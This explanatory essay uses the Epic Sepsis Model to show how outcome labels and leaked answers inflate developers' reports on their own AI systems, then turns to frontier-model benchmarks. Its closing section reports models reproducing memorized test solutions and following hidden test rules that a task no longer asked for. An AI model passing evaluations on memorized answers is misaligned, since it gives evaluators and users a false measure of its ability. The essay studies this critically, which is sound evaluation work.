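# What the Epic Sepsis Model teaches about trusting AI developers' evaluations of their own systems

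## The sepsis model, its vendor's figures and the first outside test

The Epic Sepsis Model (ESM) is a program that uses a hospital patient's electronic record to estimate how likely the patient is to develop sepsis. Epic Systems makes the model and sells the record software in which it runs. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the model. Epic told them that it was fairly good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent test, and their figure for this ability was considerably lower than Epic's.

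Like Epic, the companies that build the most capable AI systems test their own products and publish the results, and outsiders often have little else to go on. The sepsis model is a useful case for learning how to read such results because outsiders tested the model themselves, and later work has explained much of the disagreement between their results and Epic's.

### Sepsis and early warning

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection runs out of control and damages organs. According to the CDC's *About Sepsis* page, at least 1.7 million US adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care. One in three adults who die in an American hospital had sepsis during that stay.

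Sepsis is also hard to detect. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) notes that no validated reference test exists. Signs such as a racing heart or breathlessness have many other causes, and doctors can often be sure only in hindsight. *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (MedCity News, 2021) gives an example from Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician. One of his patients had a fast-moving lung disease that made him short of breath and sped up his heart, and Epic's tool flagged possible sepsis two or three times a day.

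The case for early warning rests on the idea that delayed treatment increases deaths, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control*, an analysis of 4,792 patients in forty German hospitals, deaths within 28 days rose by 0.42% for each hour that antimicrobial drugs were delayed. But compared with patients treated within one hour, only those who waited more than six hours did significantly worse; those who waited three to six hours did not. *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, which covered 2,215 patients, found that an extra hour made no detectable difference to deaths in hospital. Neither study assigned delays at random, and doctors tend to treat the sickest patients sooner, which may hide some of the harm of waiting. Still, if long delays cause most of the harm, an alert is most useful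 when it reaches staff hours before they would have acted anyway, and of little use when the patient is already on antibiotics.

### How the first version works

Epic released the first version, ESM v1, in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A Colorado hospital group already held a licence in 2017. Epic has since released a second version, ESM v2, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first in August 2025.

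By today's standards v1 is a simple piece of machinery, a penalized logistic regression. In a logistic regression every input has a weight. The program multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a curve that turns any number into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

The x's are facts about the patient and the b's are the weights. A high heart rate might raise the sum and a normal blood pressure might lower it. A fitting procedure finds the weights that best match past cases after subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, which is why the method is called "penalized". The penalty shrinks weights that are large because of a coincidence in the data, so the model is more likely to work on new patients.

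*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the past cases came from 405,000 patient encounters. These took place at three health care organizations that Epic has not named, and *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's hospital was not among them. Epic used hospital billing codes to decide which of these patients had had sepsis. Bennett and colleagues list the model's inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures, so some of them record what clinicians had already decided to do.

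The model produces a score from 0 to 100, which can be read as the estimated percentage chance of sepsis. Michigan's system recalculated it every 15 minutes during the period the 2021 study covered; the Colorado hospitals did so only about every two hours. Each hospital picks a threshold, and the software raises an alert for any score at or above it. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. Such a low threshold can make sense because most hospital patients never develop sepsis, and a patient with a 6% chance of something this dangerous may well deserve a second look.

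### How to measure a warning system

Take 100 patients, 10 of whom have sepsis, and suppose a model flags 20 of the 100, including 6 of the 10.

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags. Here it is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model does not flag. It flagged 14 of the 90 patients without sepsis and did not flag the other 76, so specificity is 84%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are positive. Here it is 6 out of 20, or 30%. PPV matters most to the nurse who answers the alert, because it measures how often the trip to the bedside will turn out to be about sepsis.

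PPV depends partly on how common the condition is. If only 1 patient in 100 had sepsis, rather than 1 in 10, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 4%.

All three measures also change with the threshold. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Our 100 patients make 900 such pairs (10 times 90), and if the patient with sepsis scores higher in 720 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

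Internal validation tests a model on data from the sites that supplied the data used to build it, which for ESM v1 would mean more patients from Epic's three organizations. External validation uses data from somewhere else, such as Michigan. A model can pick up patterns specific to the hospitals it was built on, such as how readily their doctors order a certain blood test, and these patterns will improve its score in an internal validation.

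### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic put the model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* traced that range to the company's internal documentation and to data Epic had presented with researchers from other health systems. An Epic report that Aquino described in the pathology magazine *CAP Today* gave a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4%, and 50% at a threshold of 40%.

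Before 2021, hospitals could find a second opinion on the model in the Colorado paper. Bennett and colleagues ran the model on 8,206 hospitalizations at five hospitals and got an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the warning score those hospitals had been using. This result favours the model, and Epic cited the paper when the Michigan results came out. But one of the paper's authors worked for Epic, so the evaluation was not independent, and the team used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis, which made its method similar to Epic's.

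The Michigan team, including first author Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published its study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They looked back at every adult admitted to the university's hospital between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019, a total of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations. They defined sepsis using criteria close to those of the CDC and of Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and found it in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

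A patient who stays for four days gets several hundred scores, so the researchers had to reduce these to one per hospitalization. The usual method, which Kamran and colleagues describe, takes the highest score before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. This mimics the alert on the ward, which goes off the first time a score reaches the threshold.

At Michigan, the model's AUROC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model beat guessing by 0.13, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 in Epic's documents. By this measure, at least half of the advertised skill was missing. Chance cannot explain a difference that large in a sample this size.

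The team also counted what happened at Michigan's threshold of 6. It reported 6,971 hospitalizations with an alert and 1,709 cases of sepsis without one, and subtraction supplies the rest:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The first column shows a sensitivity of 33%, so the model missed two out of three sepsis cases. The second shows a specificity of 83%, which still meant more than six thousand false alarms, because 17% of hospitalizations without sepsis triggered an alert. The model raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations, and only 12% of those alerts concerned a patient with sepsis. According to Singh, staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

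In 183 of the 843 sepsis cases with an alert, staff had not given antibiotics in good time. These are the patients whose care an alert could have changed, and they make up 7% of all the sepsis cases. MedCity News and others reported that the model had caught 7% of the cases that clinicians missed, which is a different quantity. Epic cited the 183 cases in its product's favor, saying that the model, run in real time, would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been overlooked. Finding that many such patients in under a year justifies some extra work, but nearly 7,000 alerts is a lot, and staff who see mostly false alarms learn to ignore them.

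Several news reports also said that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a misreading of the AUROC. At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of hospitalizations correctly (the 843 and the 29,775 in the table). A program that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly, because sepsis is uncommon. The example shows why researchers avoid plain accuracy for rare conditions, and how easily a figure's meaning changes when others report it.

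Michigan is a single academic medical centre, and hospitals differ, so its result may not hold elsewhere. When Wong and colleagues later ran v1 at four health systems, including Michigan, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. They used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency patients, so their figures are not exactly comparable with those of 2021. But the spread is wide enough that another hospital could not have relied on either Epic's range or Michigan's 0.63 to predict how the model would perform there.

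Epic disputed the study, arguing mainly that Michigan's threshold was too low for general use. The Michigan researchers did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Malcom's news release for the university, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, paraphrases Singh as adding that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, then quotes him: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

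Two teams can each do a correct calculation on the same model and get 0.63 and 0.83, and a reader who sees only the 0.83 can't tell from it that the other result is possible. This makes the lesson more complicated than it would be if Epic had invented its numbers, which would only show that readers should beware of dishonest developers.

### Developers' reports on frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind the best-known chatbots. When developers release one, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports their own tests of the model. The system card is the closest equivalent in this field to the information sheet that Epic gave its customers, but it is public and often far longer.

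A system card typically holds two sorts of result. For benchmark scores, the developer runs the model on a fixed set of problems, in programming or mathematics for example, marks the answers with a scoring rule, and reports the share that were right. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure skills the developer hopes not to find, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. These results inform decisions about safeguards, because many developers have promised to add more once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

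In both types of test, the developer usually chooses the tasks, defines success, sets up the software around the model and writes up the results. Epic made the same kinds of choices. Each of these choices can change the result, even when made honestly.

A developer's report on its own model is often the most detailed information anyone has published about it, so it is too useful to dismiss. But a hospital that read 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's sheet and expected the same on its own wards was taking the report at face value. How much to believe depends on the particulars of the test, and Singh's remark suggests looking first at the rule that decides what counts as a case.

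## Checking what outcome was scored

Researchers call the rule that determines which cases count as positive, and from what moment, the outcome label. Every figure in an evaluation depends on it, because a model's answers can only be judged right or wrong against some record of what happened. Checking the label means asking whether what the developer counted as a success is what the user needs.

### Billing codes and clinical signs

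Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Singh explained to Malcom that Epic defined the onset as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Billing codes are already in the record, so a company can label 405,000 encounters without anyone reading a chart. But Singh pointed out that billing practices differ between hospitals, and between services within one hospital, and that codes alone are probably a poor guide to who has sepsis.

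Michigan's label put more weight on the patient's condition. The 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, combined two definitions. One was the CDC's surveillance criteria. The other counted a diagnosis code only if the patient also had two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as a fever and a racing heart, and one sign of a failing organ, all within six hours of one another.

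Suppose a patient meets Michigan's criteria at 2 p.m., the model's score crosses the threshold at 5 p.m., and a doctor orders antibiotics at 8 p.m. By Epic's rule the sepsis began at 8, so the alert came three hours early and counts as a success. By Michigan's rule the sepsis began at 2, so the alert came three hours late and the case counts as missed. Suppose a second patient has sepsis that nobody recognizes, so the hospital never bills for it. By Epic's rule this patient does not have sepsis, so an alert would count as a false alarm and the absence of one would count as correct.

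So a model can do well on Epic's label by predicting which patients doctors are about to treat for sepsis. The inputs to Epic's model include some of those doctors' orders, which makes this prediction easier. Epic also fitted the model to this label, so its weights reflect what doctors noticed. As Singh put it, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis", and hospitals buy a warning system to catch the patients they miss.

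The Michigan data allow a rough estimate of how often the model caught patients whom staff treated late. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients without an alert still got antibiotics no later than three hours after onset. That leaves about 680 patients whom the model missed and staff treated late. The model flagged another 183 whom staff treated late, so it caught about a fifth of the roughly 860 late-treated patients. Neither Epic's AUROC nor Michigan's measures this share, though it is arguably the number a hospital should care about most.

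### One model under three definitions

Older studies of ESM v1 give a first idea of how much the label can change a score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite one team that used diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range, whereas Michigan got 0.63. But the teams worked at different hospitals, so the label was not the only difference between the studies.

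Dutta and colleagues' own study varied only the definition of sepsis used as the label. They ran ESM v2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, from March to August 2024. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but the scores could not affect anyone's treatment because clinicians never saw them. The team compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three standard definitions of sepsis.

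Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and v2 was trained on it. Medicare judges hospitals by the SEP-1 measure, and the team built a version that a computer could apply. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is for tracking sepsis across the population.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC, all encounters | AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | PPV | Median warning |
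|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.84 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

(The last two columns depend on a threshold. It was 9 for Sepsis-3 and may differ for the other two.)

The definitions identify different patients. Among 135,163 emergency patients whom the hospital did not admit, 374 met the Sepsis-3 definition and six met the CDC's definition, the ASE. The ASE requires sustained antibiotic treatment, which hospitals rarely have on record for patients they sent home.

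Across all encounters, the choice of label changes the AUROC by 0.09, perhaps half of the 0.13 to 0.20 gap between Epic's figures for v1 and Michigan's. Michigan tested only hospitalized patients, though, and among patients admitted from the emergency department the spread between labels grows to 0.15. This comparison is suggestive at best, because ESM v2 is a different kind of model from v1 and none of these three definitions is a billing label. Still, a difference in labels can clearly produce much of a gap like the one at Michigan.

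No sepsis definition gives the best result on every metric. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest PPV, partly because it counts more patients as cases. By choosing different definitions, a vendor and a critic could truthfully report AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 for the same model.

When Epic and outsiders use the same label, their results are much closer. Epic's validation of v2 used Sepsis-3 and gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with the 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues found. The shared label may not fully explain the similarity, because Mass General Brigham had trained its copy of v2 on its own patients.

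### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Developers of frontier models have often reported programming skill as a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from twelve open-source projects. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and an automated grader runs tests that the project's programmers wrote when they fixed the problem. If the patch passes, the problem counts as solved.

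Open-source projects have a different standard. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project. Maintainers want code that works, but they also want it to be readable and to come with its own documentation and tests.

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, has compared the two standards twice. For its *Research Update* (2025), it gave 18 tasks from two large projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The model's patches passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. One of those four got the main function wrong, and all four lacked adequate tests. The staff guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, compared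 with 1.3 hours for the original work, so these patches were useful even though they were unfinished.

Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and METR's staff were standing in for the maintainers. In the follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of these.

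METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human patches. A model whose patches they accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automated grader's scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' with this adjustment, and 35 points higher without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

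METR told the maintainers not to mind if a patch came without its own tests, which favoured the models because a good patch would normally include them. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated grader's tests. This worked against the models, because switching from tests to maintainers could then lower a model's unadjusted score but not raise it. METR checked the assumption on a small sample covering 27 problems and found one where the grader had rejected a valid patch. Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient, because they are written to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes this problem.

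How much the gap matters depends on what the user wants. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, which anyone would count as a failure. Others were verbose or ignored the project's style, which matters far more in a library with hundreds of contributors than in a script that someone will run once. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and try again, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models, although the two standards would still differ.

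### Points for an answer, or one right decision

Health advice can't be checked by running a test suite, so OpenAI built HealthBench, a benchmark of thousands of medical conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each reply earns or loses points on a list of criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria, which might award points for telling the user to seek urgent care or deduct points for a factual error. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grades each reply against the criteria.

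OpenAI checked this automatic grader against 60,896 grades from physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got almost the same result, a macro-F1 of 0.71. (F1 combines sensitivity and PPV into a single score of at most 1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".) A score of 0.71 is well short of perfect, but physicians also disagree with one another. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven subject areas.

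Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined the criteria in a later version, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. They asked five AI models to look for faults in each conversation's list of criteria. In 89% of conversations, at least three of the five judged that the list left out something the user's message called for. This is weak evidence, because the five often disagreed about which criteria were faulty and no physician confirmed their verdicts. A firmer result came from splitting criteria that bundled several demands, so that partial answers got partial credit. This changed scores by up to 15.9 points on the conversations affected, but the ranking of the six models compared stayed the same.

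In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues scored a much narrower outcome, whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, could tell people how urgently they needed care. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes the design. Clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions, the team ran each in 16 variants for 960 responses, and three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were.

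These tests show how health advice can be good by one reasonable standard and bad by another, though they don't give two figures for one system, as Epic and Michigan did. A reply can earn points for accuracy, clarity and sensible follow-up questions and still tell someone with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow. A good list of criteria would deduct points for that, but the deduction is only one part of the total score, and for the person having the attack, that one decision matters more than the total.

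*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the triage result the same scrutiny. The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all from 16 variants of four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of a diabetic emergency. These were the only cases whose correct answer was unambiguously the emergency department. The test also required the chatbot to reply with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people usually talk to a chatbot.

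Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get ChatGPT Health in their region, so they ran the original cases on six other models. With the original format, the models under-rated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17% of responses. With a patient-style message, they did so in 50% of responses when they answered in ordinary prose and 21% when they answered by choosing a letter. All the prose answers counted as under-rating the urgency had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had one level for going to the emergency department now and another for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, with nothing in between, and the graders put these answers in the lower one.

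An earlier experiment by the same team found the opposite effect. On an asthma case the team had written, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never picked the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in prose. The format therefore doesn't shift scores in a consistent direction, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

### Outsiders choose labels too

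Epic could reasonably reply that Michigan also chose a definition of sepsis, and that their results differ because the two definitions differ. Singh came close to agreeing. Healthcare Innovation reports that he told people on Twitter not to be "dunking" on Epic and attributed the discrepancy to Epic's unusual choice of billing codes.

None of the outside labels in this section is neutral. The clinical definitions of sepsis also depend on clinicians. Dutta and colleagues date Sepsis-3 from a culture or an antibiotic, so if nobody suspects an infection, the patient may never count as a case under that definition either. In the triage study, a physician reviewed 15 of the most disputed answers, and the physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the official range in only six.

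Maintainers' decisions have similar problems. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at five software projects that merged 41% of changes by AI agents and 80% of changes by people. Many of the human authors could merge their own work, so the gap is not a reliable measure of quality. In one project, people merged 136 of their own changes without anyone else's approval. Among changes that a third party had approved, the merge rates were 95% for agents and 96% for people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which draws on a manual inspection of 717 agent-written changes, likewise concludes that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent, because some rejections come from a project's workflow.

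The objection is weaker than it seems, because a label can be open to dispute and still be much better than another for a given purpose. Epic's label is the right one for a hospital that wants to forecast how many sepsis cases it will bill for, and SEP-1 is right for one that wants to improve its standing with Medicare. But for finding patients whom staff have overlooked, a label that depends on the staff having noticed is about the worst available, whoever chose it. Researchers can also measure how reliable a label is. METR used human patches to do this for the maintainers' judgments, and OpenAI did it for its grader by comparing it with physicians.

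A report has to define the outcome precisely enough for someone else to apply the definition, including the moment from which a case counts. Otherwise, readers can't tell a disagreement about definitions from a failure of the model. The report should also say who or what applied the definition and how often two judges agreed. Scoring the model under at least one other plausible definition would show whether the result depends on that choice. False alarms and missed emergencies should be reported separately because they call for different remedies.

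Some reports already do much of this. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) defines its main outcome, fixed in advance, as the share of emergencies that a chatbot rated as less urgent. It reports over-rating separately and explains how it calculated both. Releasing the cases and responses is better still, because readers can then apply their own labels. Ramaswamy's team released theirs, which let Fraile Navarro and colleagues discover that the 52% came from four case descriptions. ChatGPT Health under-rated one of the four in the versions without the added variations.

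## Checking for leaked answers

Even with a well-chosen label, a test will overstate a model's performance if the model has access to the answers. Researchers call this leakage. It happens when a model under test uses information that it wouldn't have in real use, or that would arrive too late to help.

Answers can leak in three ways. The model's inputs can reveal the answer, as when a patient's record shows that a doctor has already ordered treatment for sepsis. The test questions or their solutions can be in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. And a model with tools can look up the answer during the test, for example on the web.

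ESM v1's weakness is that its inputs encode the answer. It can't look up answers, because it is a fixed formula, and Epic did not build it on Michigan's patients. Frontier models are more prone to contamination and look-ups, because developers train them on large parts of the public internet and often test them with tools.

### Scores that rise after the doctor acts

The 2021 Michigan study counted each patient's scores up to the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis. By then a doctor had often begun to act, and Kamran and colleagues set out to measure how much this helped the model. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They looked for four orders that suggest a doctor suspects sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a lab test for bacteria in the blood) and a test for lactate,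 which rises when organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

The team then calculated the model's results three times, changing only which scores were eligible. As in the 2021 study, they used each patient's highest eligible score to represent the whole stay and set the threshold at 6.

| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
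|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Moving the cut-off changes the AUROC by 0.40, which is at least twice the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. With the strictest cut-off, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Its PPV of 5% is about the same as the share of hospitalizations that involved sepsis, so staff would have found as many cases by picking the same number of patients at random.

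A doctor's orders can raise a model's AUROC. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 3 and 5, and three patients without it score 2, 4 and 6. That makes six pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient who scores 3 ranks above one patient without sepsis, and the patient who scores 5 ranks above two, so the model ranks three of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.50. Now doctors examine the two patients with sepsis and order antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and the model, which uses medications as an input, raises these patients' scores to 7 and 9. Both now score higher than everyone without sepsis, so the AUROC is 1.0. At a threshold of 6, sensitivity has risen from zero to 100%. The doctors learn nothing from the higher scores, because the scores rose in response to their own decision to treat.

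Something like this seems to have happened at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they counted only those from before fluids, which is hardly lower than with no such limit. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they already strongly suspect sepsis, so the model appears to have been picking up that suspicion. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

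It is unclear how much late scores raised Epic's own figures. Epic dated sepsis from the clinician's intervention, so a test that used only scores up to that moment would have excluded most of the late ones.

Part of the drop occurs simply because less information is available early in a stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate this effect from that of leaked answers, the team built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Moving the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment lowered the baseline model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's from 0.62 to 0.47.

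If the baseline model's drop of 0.09 fairly measures how much performance falls when a model has only earlier data, then reliance on doctors' orders accounts for only about 0.06 of Epic's drop of 0.15. This split is rough and comes from one medical centre, but it suggests that predicting sepsis before doctors suspect it is hard for any model of this type. The larger drop, from 0.87 to 0.62, comes from excluding scores the model produced after the patient had met the criteria, when nobody needs a prediction.

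Epic did not dispute these numbers in its reply to Becker's Hospital Review. Its spokesperson said that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower and that patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Both sides could be right, because an alert about a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis might still help if it leads to faster treatment. But then the model is a reminder, and a hospital could perhaps get the same benefit from a much simpler rule, such as an alert whenever someone orders a blood culture. The evidence on speed is also mixed, since Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

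### Test questions in the training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways that questions from public benchmarks can enter a frontier model's training data. Developers may scrape the benchmark's own files from the web, scrape blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, or use training sets that contain similar questions and answers. Someone may also include the test on purpose to raise a score. Only the last is plainly dishonest, but outsiders can't tell from the score which of the four happened.

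SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems, is especially exposed to leaks because both the problems and their solutions come from public projects. OpenAI created the set in 2024. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the set in February 2026 to find out whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concludes that the test is at fault in two ways.

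Many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% had serious flaws, most often because the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. OpenAI selected the 138 problems for their difficulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the full set. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500.

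The models had also been trained on some of the answers. The unfair tests helped to reveal this, because a model is unlikely to pass one unless it was trained on the original solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared in around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI does not claim that all 31 successes came from memory. If they did, they would account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

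OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem over 15 turns, trying different approaches to draw out anything they remembered. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the description. In one example, Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for this. The audit establishes that all three models had seen some of the problems, but OpenAI gives only examples and no count, so we can't tell how much this raised their scores.

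To measure how leaked answers affect a model's score, researchers must control what the model has seen. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) did this with 2,048 invented programming tasks. Each task had four options, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact, so a model without the fact could only guess. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the facts for half of the tasks, and compared how the two copies did on the same task. Seeing the facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the layout of the underlying database or program changed.

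These amounts don't apply to frontier models, because the two models in the experiment, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, are smaller, and each fact appeared 64 times in their extra training. But the benefit can probably survive a change of wording in frontier models too, so a developer doesn't solve the problem by removing only exact copies of test questions from its training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can remain and still lead a model to the right answer.

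The amount of contamination differs greatly between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced four programming problems in their original order, including a spelling mistake.

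The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. They then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. HumanEval, in the first column of figures, is a set of short programming problems.

| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
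|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. But it also misses leaks that are not word for word, so a low count doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the answers. On HumanEval+, a version of the same problems with more tests, the researchers' rule flags only 6.1% of problems as leaked for ERNIE, presumably because the reference answers differ.

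The same paper looked for signs that finished models had memorized tests. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out on a computer, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did this on one task. An automatic judge identified these cases, and some may be good guesses. In one, the model listed the vocal ranges for a four-part harmony, which a trained musician might also have known. The paper cites stronger evidence from an earlier audit. When the auditors edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the hidden rule.

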